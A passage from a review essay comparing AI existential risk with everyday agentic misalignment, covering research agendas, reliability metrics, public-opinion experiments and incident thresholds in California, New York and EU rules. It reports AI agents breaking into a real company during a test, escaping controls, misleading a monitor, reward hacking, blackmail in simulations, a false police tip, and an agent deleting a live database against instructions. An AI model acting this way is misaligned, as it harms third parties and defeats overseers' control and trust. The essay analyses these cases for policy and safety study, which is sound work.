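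This part of his argument is weaker. It depends on how fast companies would have moved without the method, which nobody can observe. Powerful systems that ignored their users would also hardly be safer. He is more convincing when he says that controlling a superintelligence and being safe from it are different. If he is right, much of the existential risk would remain even if agents were perfectly obedient, and the remaining work would be about who can use them and for what.

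### Unreliable agents and slower harm

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) connects agents' everyday failures to both kinds of risk. He observes that AI agents are much more capable than reliable. An agent that succeeds at a task 80 per cent of the time will succeed four times in a row only 41 per cent of the time. Taking over the world would involve many difficult steps against determined opposition. An AI system running a secret criminal enterprise, for instance, would have to go months or years without getting caught. Skorburg therefore considers an AI takeover very unlikely for now.

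Skorburg worries more about what people will do to make agents reliable. Waymo's driverless taxis began in marked-off parts of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was sunny. By June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg expects that making agents reliable will usually mean rebuilding human work around what AI can do. A hospital that had reorganised its records, staffing and training around an agent couldn't easily go back, even if the agent turned out worse than expected. He thinks the most plausible existential risks come from handing work to AI in ways that are hard to reverse.

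Skorburg's argument about takeover has a gap. At the same success rate that makes four successes in a row unlikely, an agent has a 99.8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. Unreliability protects people when a failure alerts them or uses up something the agent needs. It offers little protection against an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, and in the 2026 incidents Anthropic took months to find one of the break-ins. A lasting takeover would still need far more than one lucky break-in, so Skorburg may well be right about the overall odds.

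The claim about slower harm also needs qualifying. Skorburg cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 68 per cent of the working agents they could measure took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The organisations using these agents have kept people in charge because they know the agents are unreliable. The handover that Skorburg fears would become likely if agents became reliable enough for managers to stop checking them but still failed in ways that mattered.

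### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual loss treat people as passive. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects AI to take different paths in different places, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly.

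Jedlička overstates how much the two papers leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolutions at some length. They argue that these methods work because employers need workers and rulers need soldiers, and that AI would remove the need. The example of the machine-breakers doesn't settle the matter, since Jedlička himself notes that their direct impact was often short-lived.

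The point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Permanent disempowerment of humanity has to happen everywhere, so one large country that kept its people in charge might be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such a country would fall behind economically and militarily. Whether it would depends on how much it would lose by keeping people involved, which nobody knows. Resistance wouldn't necessarily be peaceful. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most powerful systems exist, because people will act on what they expect AI to do.

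### Whether the loss would be permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Evidence that AI makes most corporate decisions would support the first condition, but it would not settle whether people could realistically regain their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues reasonably explain why recovery could become impossible, but their explanation applies mainly to the end of the process. Once machines do nearly all the work and staff the security forces, a general strike would achieve nothing. Long before that, voters could still tax AI companies or ban automated policing. The comparison with oil states also leaves some room for hope. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. But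 Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so its example can't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its people's labor.

Kasirzadeh's argument for permanence is weaker. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly around the world, but economies and supply chains mostly recovered, so it gives little support to the claim that a collapse would be permanent. She describes in detail how society falls apart in her scenario, but says much less about why the survivors could never rebuild.

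### Whether "existential" has been stretched

Kulveit and colleagues point out that Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks already had a category in which evolutionary development gradually erodes humanity's potential or its core values. Bostrom called such endings whimpers and noted that early choices might determine whether one eventually happened. His later definition of existential risk does not require the destruction of humanity's potential to be quick.

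Nielsen says he uses "xrisk" loosely, as shorthand for both extinction and events that might "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, since such events could lead to extinction. This is convenient in a talk, but a reader could accept his case that superintelligence could help a cult cause a terrible pandemic without accepting that humanity would never recover. Kasirzadeh is more careful and offers a weaker version of her hypothesis, about accumulative catastrophic risk. Most of her practical advice, such as having regulators in different sectors share data about disruptions, would be just as sensible under that version.

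Relative disempowerment is the hardest case. Kulveit and colleagues call it "an enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's standard of living falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. But most people alive today have almost no influence over what the world economy produces, and few would call their situation an existential catastrophe. The difference may be that people today can still organise to change the system, and in that future they couldn't. If so, whether a rich and peaceful world run by obedient machines counts as a catastrophe depends on whether its inhabitants could still change how it is run.

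## Research agendas that leave extinction out, and experiments on public attention

Researchers have studied harmful behaviour by AI systems for years without relying on arguments about extinction. Their work is useful for judging what would be lost by separating agentic misalignment from existential risk, because it includes problems that people can find and solve without asking about humanity's survival, and leaves out others that they would probably miss unless they asked. Critics of existential-risk arguments also say that talk of extinction distracts from nearer harms, and two political scientists have tested part of that claim.

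### Accidents without superintelligence

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, proposed a research agenda on accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Much of the public discussion at the time was about superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. They answered that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They illustrated five problems with a fictional robot that cleans offices:

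- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and people don't have time to check every item.
- Safe exploration: it should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
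- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

Even protecting the vase is hard, because a designer can penalise breaking it but can't list everything else the robot should leave alone. A penalty for any change to the office would make the robot resist changes that other people make. Amodei and colleagues also considered a penalty for influence, which would discourage the robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. But one common measure of influence depends on how many different outcomes an agent can bring about. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent very little influence by that measure, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. The penalty might even lead the robot to break the vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

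This is close to research on existential risk. Turner and colleagues' theorem is also about agents that keep their options open, and Amodei and colleagues mention the problem of agents that stop people from shutting them down. They also expected all five problems to matter more as AI took on more important work. They were right about reward hacking, which Anthropic suspects contributed to the reckless behaviour in the 2026 break-ins.

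"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers problems that were ready for experiments in 2016, which left out behaviour that appears only in stronger systems. Its example of a cleaning robot might hide from people who would point out new messes, but it doesn't recognise when it is being tested, or behave well for a year to get its owners to give it the keys to the building. Researchers could solve all five of the paper's problems for robots like this one and still know little about Bostrom's treacherous turn.

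*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real cases and finds a different kind of gap, in aspects that the 2016 definitions don't adequately cover. The agenda can therefore seem too narrow both to people who fear extinction and to people who care mainly about present harms.

### Harms from more agentic systems

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wrote for researchers in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Some people in that field object that calling software an "agent" hides the humans responsible for it. Chan and colleagues reply that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so developers can be responsible for what their agents do. They treat agency as a matter of degree, with four marks:

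- Underspecification: people give the system a goal without saying how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if someone had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions over a long period.

With a search engine, for example, the user still has to choose and read the papers for a literature review. A system that writes the whole review when given only the topic is more agentic. A factory robot may work without an operator, but Chan and colleagues wouldn't call it an agent, because it affects nothing beyond the product it is making.

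They expect some of the harms to be slow and widespread. They cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise rents across the United States, though no single decision about a flat would have looked important. They also worry about recommendation systems that plan ahead, because these can improve their results by changing what users want.

Other harms concern power. People could hand decisions to AI systems until nobody understands why those decisions are made, or a small group of software developers, executives and investors could gain even more control. Chan and colleagues also discuss harms that nobody has identified yet, which could come from reward hacking or from convergent instrumental goals such as acquiring money. They cite early evidence that more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express such goals, but caution that expressing a goal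 is different from pursuing it. In the blackmail experiments two years later, the models did take action, though only in a simulation.

A paper whose argument doesn't depend on extinction therefore arrives at two of the main ideas in the existential-risk literature, instrumental convergence and the loss of human control. It also makes some proposals familiar from that literature, including limits on computing power and a ban on highly agentic systems in fields such as energy, finance and the military.

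The paper gives no way to distinguish a temporary loss of control from a permanent one. Suppose a government let an AI system set its taxes, regretted it and took the power back five years later. Chan and colleagues' definition of collective disempowerment would cover both this case and a handover that nobody could ever reverse. A researcher who wants to prevent both might start with the same safeguards, but only the irreversible handover is a reason to devote substantial resources to keeping the decision reversible.

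### A review of 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research to find out how much of it addresses ordinary problems. Kasirzadeh also wrote the paper on accumulative existential risk, so the review comes from researchers who take the subject seriously. They searched Scopus and Web of Science in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. They sorted the risks into eight types. The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on mislabelled or distorted data. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, and it included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

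They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They also suggest that tying it to existential risk may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt predictions of existential catastrophe to resist safety measures.

The review shows that a great deal of safety research doesn't depend on a view about extinction, but it is less informative about the proportion that does. The search terms included every word beginning with "robust", which brought in many papers on noisy data, and the review left out online forums and most unpublished papers, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Bareis and colleagues searched the same two databases for phrases such as "human extinction" and found a very different literature. The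 three drawbacks are also claims about how people react, which a collection of technical papers can't confirm.

### Measuring reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the engineering approach to current agents. In one of its examples, an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Whether this was misalignment or incompetence depends on why the assistant did it, but the paper can leave that question open because it measures only how an agent behaves.

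They use twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. For consistency of outcomes, they calculate

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks, p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, and the sum covers all the tasks. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1 on it, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores only 0.36, because its user can't rely on either result.

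Over two years, agents became much more capable but only slightly more reliable. Their reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. On the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke the rules much less often, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

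The safety score is the most relevant to existential risk:

Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues give a minor violation a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4 per cent of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits serious violations in 1 per cent. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate constraint because averages can hide rare disasters. But the scale still stops at 1, so nothing can count as worse than a serious violation, and exposing one customer's data could already be one. This makes sense for an airline's booking agent, which can't do anything much worse, but someone who feared an existential catastrophe would need a scale without that ceiling.

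Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable agent can still pursue goals its user didn't intend. Bostrom's paperclip machine might score very well in testing, since it would be consistent, careful and accurate about its own abilities. One of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company in the 2026 break-ins, but the refund tasks on τ-bench would have given it no opportunity to do so. The study's other limits are that it used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and relied on another language model to judge violations.

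Better reliability could also speed up the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies might use good scores to justify deploying agents too early. They want stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for those whose work a person checks. Such requirements would address an early handover, but not one that happened because the agents really had become reliable.

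### The case for naming existential safety

Critch and Krueger (2020) thought that researchers should discuss extinction explicitly, but they knew of no technical research agenda that did so at length. They suggested this was partly because most work relevant to humanity's survival is also relevant to smaller problems, which authors use to make their explanations concrete. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, they describe 29 research directions and consider how each might help humanity survive and what harm it might do. Krueger also worked on Chan and colleagues' later paper, so the two approaches can appeal to the same person.

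Critch and Krueger's best argument for naming existential safety as the goal is that it makes researchers ask which solutions will last. They accepted that the AI systems of 2020 posed no existential risk, and thought that solutions to those systems' problems could help later if they also worked on more powerful systems. But a technique that works now and fails later could give people "a false sense of security". For example, having a person approve every action works well while the person can understand the actions and has time to consider them. Researchers concerned with existential safety have to ask what happens when neither is true, while a company with a modest office agent has no reason to. Critch and Krueger consider this question an important source of research problems in its own right.

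The question is useful even to people who doubt that AI will cause extinction. Kutasov and colleagues faced it when some of their retraining improved Claude's test score but not its results in broader audits.

In *ARCHES*, Critch and Krueger focus on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because extinction is fairly concrete and almost everyone wants to avoid it. Loi and colleagues would object that this agreement disappears once people ask how much preventing extinction is worth. But *ARCHES* depends less than many similar works on treating humanity as one party. It has separate research directions for one person instructing one AI system and for many people dealing with many systems. It also doesn't require superintelligence, and its dangerous scenarios include economic displacement and people becoming too dependent on machines.

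In the AI Frontiers essay, Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein remain concerned about existential risk, but for different reasons. They think language models have roughly human goals because they learned to imitate people. Newer reasoning models also have a second phase of training that rewards them for reaching correct answers in subjects such as mathematics. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose strategies often seem alien to people, so the models' goals could become less human too. If Salib and Goldstein are right, good behaviour in a model that mostly imitates is weak evidence that its successors will behave well. Critch and Krueger were concerned with the same problem of finding solutions that last.

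Salib and Goldstein also argue that human-like goals would not make AI safe, since people with human goals fight wars over resources. They propose letting sufficiently capable AI systems own property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits, so that the systems would gain more from cooperation than from violence. Researchers who study only misbehaviour would probably never consider this, because it addresses a conflict that could arise even if training went fairly well. But the proposal could worsen a different existential risk, since AI systems that earned and kept money could outbid people for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

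Salib makes a more reassuring argument about self-improvement. An AI system that considered building a more capable successor would face the same difficulty as human developers, because it couldn't be sure that the successor would share its goals. It might therefore decide not to build one. The argument is less reassuring if people tell AI systems to build successors, or if a system learns to pass on its goals before people learn to pass on theirs.

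### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

If talk of extinction reduced concern about nearer harms, that would be a practical reason to keep the two apart, whether or not they are logically separable. Hoes and Gilardi tested for this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

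The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the writing style consistent across topics, the researchers used real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

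The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value accounts for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
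| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result favours the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the effect just missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. In the third, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

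These are good experiments on a narrow question. They measured responses to five headlines, not to years of coverage. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a nine, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with limited time for AI has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore concludes that the result counts against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

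In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support the post's claim about what readers worry about, but they provide no evidence about how institutions spend their money.

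Another objection is that warnings of extinction don't engage the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they conclude that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern. They work for organisations that try to influence public opinion or policy, so they have a professional interest in which messages work, but no obvious reason to prefer one. Ten months later, an extinction warning got far more attention than they might have expected.

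### The debate of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought their safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

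A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Amodei was first author on the 2016 agenda that advised researchers to discuss accidents without extreme scenarios.

Coxon complained about a race to build future systems, but news coverage soon connected his complaint to what agents had already done. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the summer's break-ins and says they "seemed to reflect one of the biggest fears around AI", an irreversible catastrophe or the subjugation of humanity. Hubinger gave his estimate as a personal view about the next decade, and the models had been trying to win security exercises, but a reader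 could easily take the break-ins as evidence for the estimate.

Several commentators wanted to discuss something other than extinction. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of its future. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) blames exaggerated claims about AI's abilities for its premature use in war and health care. If so, the problem is misplaced trust rather than inattention to present harms. Someone who believes that AI is almost superintelligent may trust it with a diagnosis it can't make. Hoes and Gilardi's results give this idea some support, since extinction headlines made AI seem more capable, though only of causing harm.

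In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) fears people who misuse AI more than AI itself. He thinks any system powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts this inference, so Franzen's confidence depends on a disputed philosophical claim as much as warnings about extinction do.

Opinion polls suggest that people worried about both extinction and nearer harms. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll, dated the day after Coxon's resignation, in which 64 per cent of about 2,300 respondents thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually, and 80 per cent expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. He notes that the firm is aligned with the Democrats and that a think tank had criticised its earlier AI polling for leading questions. Quinnipiac University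 Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of the month, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but that they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. It also found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were still concerned about jobs.

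The polls don't show what people would have worried about if Coxon had kept quiet, so they can't rule out some distraction. But if worry about extinction had displaced other concerns, expectations of job losses would probably not have been so high in the same week.

Concern rose among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. The parties were also divided over AI risks in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called those risks very serious. The division may therefore have more to do with party politics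 than with the subject of extinction, so it does not necessarily confirm Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's fear that extinction warnings create resistance.

Some writers used the warnings to draw attention to other harms. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why private companies should have so much power over the future. It criticizes corporate power much as AlgorithmWatch does, but treats the fear of extinction as a reason to pay attention.

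In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) believes Coxon's account of what people at the AI companies think, but says nobody has convincingly explained how a superintelligence would kill every human. He argues that a decade of extinction warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that a technology is extremely powerful want to own part of it. Surveys are less able to settle this accusation than the others. He also estimates that people who warn of extinction have received close to a billion dollars in funding without producing a working solution to the main problem.

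Marcus may be right about the investors, but they also had ordinary commercial reasons to buy shares in fast-growing companies. The billion dollars came at the expense of work on nearer harms only if the donors would otherwise have paid for that work. Some might have given the money to pandemic prevention or malaria nets instead. Finding out would require records of what funders considered and turned down, which are much harder to collect than survey answers.

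## What laws and companies set as the threshold for action

Legislators and AI companies have to decide how serious a failure must be before someone is required to act. California and New York set the threshold partly by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage. The European Union lists kinds of serious harm, and a bill in the US Congress would ban some systems whether or not they had hurt anyone. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model although no such harm had occurred.

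### More than 50 people or more than a billion dollars

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first American state law specifically about the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models). According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Governor Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

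California Legislature's *SB 53* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
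- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The first item is mostly about misuse. The other two can cover agentic misalignment, but only when the damage is very large. The threshold is still far below an existential catastrophe. California's 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, was large enough to exceed it. Carlsmith's premise about expensive AI failures starts at a thousand times the dollar figure in SB 53.

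California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*).

The duty to report what has already happened depends on a second definition, of a "critical safety incident". This covers four cases:

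- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- death or injury after a model escapes its developer's control
- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves)
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour

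If developers lose control of a model and it injures one person, they must report the incident, although a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 casualties. They must report it within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and Davis Polk reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The changes brought the Act into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, and gave the state's financial regulator broad powers to write further rules. The main difference for incidents is the reporting deadline,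 which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours, against California's 15 days. The state attorney general can enforce the Act, but private citizens can't sue under it, according to IRMI.

Much agentic misalignment falls below these thresholds. Blackmail like that in the 2025 experiments would fall below them even if it happened in a real company, as would an AI assistant deleting a live customer database. An agent that stole $900 million without injuring anyone would fall below the dollar threshold.

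The definition of catastrophic risk also requires a single incident. If agents caused separate losses of $200,000 at 10,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would come close to qualifying. Kasirzadeh worries about this kind of accumulating damage. Gradual disempowerment also falls outside the definition, because people can lose influence without any model committing a crime or evading anyone's control. California's law therefore does not cover one possible route to an existential catastrophe, though it covers many disasters from which humanity would easily recover.

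SB 53 makes limited use of the assumption about intelligence, one of the three common assumptions. Its computing threshold uses the amount of computation in training as a sign of how dangerous a model could be. This measure is crude, since a smaller model with good tools might do more harm than a larger one without them, but a regulator can apply it before anyone has tested the model.

### Serious incidents in Europe

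The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can show that they are meeting those duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign the code still has to comply with the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

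The Code's safety and security chapter requires companies to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources. Much of this list resembles what Bostrom and Carlsmith describe, but under the Code a loss of control doesn't have to be permanent or affect all of humanity to count.

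Its rules on reporting are about more familiar harms. A company has to send a first report within a set time of learning that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

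In Europe, a single death meets the threshold, and so does a serious cyberattack, even if it causes no casualties. Under the Code, companies have to consider behaviour that people associate with existential risk when they assess risks in advance, but they can report incidents using the ordinary categories of accident and crime.

### A break-in and a false police tip

Two events from 2026 show how much the definitions matter. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a security test and entered a real company's database, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a killing. The table applies each set of rules to both events, assuming the rules were in force and covered the model involved.

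| Rules | Status in December 2026 | The break-in | The false tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Probably no report | No report |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Probably no report | No report |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, under a binding law | Probably a report within 5 days | Probably no report |

The break-in was a cyberattack, which is on California's list of dangerous conduct, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only other category that could apply is deceiving the developer. Mythos 5's reasoning did mislead one of Anthropic's monitors, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. The same model also created deceptive fake accounts in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, but they targeted a software maintainer, and the category covers only deception of the developer.

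The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems is a harder case, because the models did get past the company's controls. Even so, OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if the models had used deception and the escape showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute both conditions.

Under the European Code, the Mythos 5 break-in would very likely count as a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic identified it on 24 July, so a first report would have been due by 29 July. Someone could still argue that the breach wasn't serious, because an automated defence removed the package within about an hour.

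The false tip is below every threshold because it never reached an investigator. If it had led to the arrest of an innocent person, it might have met the European threshold as a breach of fundamental rights. It still wouldn't have met California's unless someone had been hurt and the model had been out of control.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, and the police heard about it nine days later, on 7 October. If the tip had been reportable, that would have met California's 15-day deadline and missed New York's 72-hour one. The model had sent the tip on 18 July, but none of these deadlines starts until the company knows that something has happened. Similarly, Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August. A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped the victim in those seven months, but a duty to search test records regularly might have.

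A state emergency office can reasonably not want a report of every minor error, such as an agent filling in the wrong form. But this means investigators see few near-misses, which they could learn from without anyone being seriously harmed. California also exempts critical incident reports from its public records law, so outside researchers may not see even the worst cases. Most of what the public knows about the break-ins of 2026 comes from companies that chose to publish it.

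### A ban based on what a system can do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill had not become law by early December. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is a priority for the Congress that meets in January 2027.

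This approach doesn't require a threshold of deaths or dollars, because it applies to what a system can do. A break-in would matter mainly as evidence that the model had a banned trait, in which case building it would already have been illegal. The false tip would hardly matter, since sending one takes very little ability.

The case for the bill depends much more than the case for SB 53 on the argument that superintelligence leads to catastrophe. A legislator who expected AI to cause only accidents on the scale of the Camp Fire would have little reason to ban a system before it existed. The magazine Reason objects that the ban would cover systems people already use. A broad list of early warning traits prohibits useful products, but with a narrow list, developers may notice a banned trait only after they have trained the system.

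### The consumer protection inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating the same incidents under consumer protection law, which has nothing to do with catastrophe. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said that the inquiry could be expensive and could lead it to change how it designs its models.

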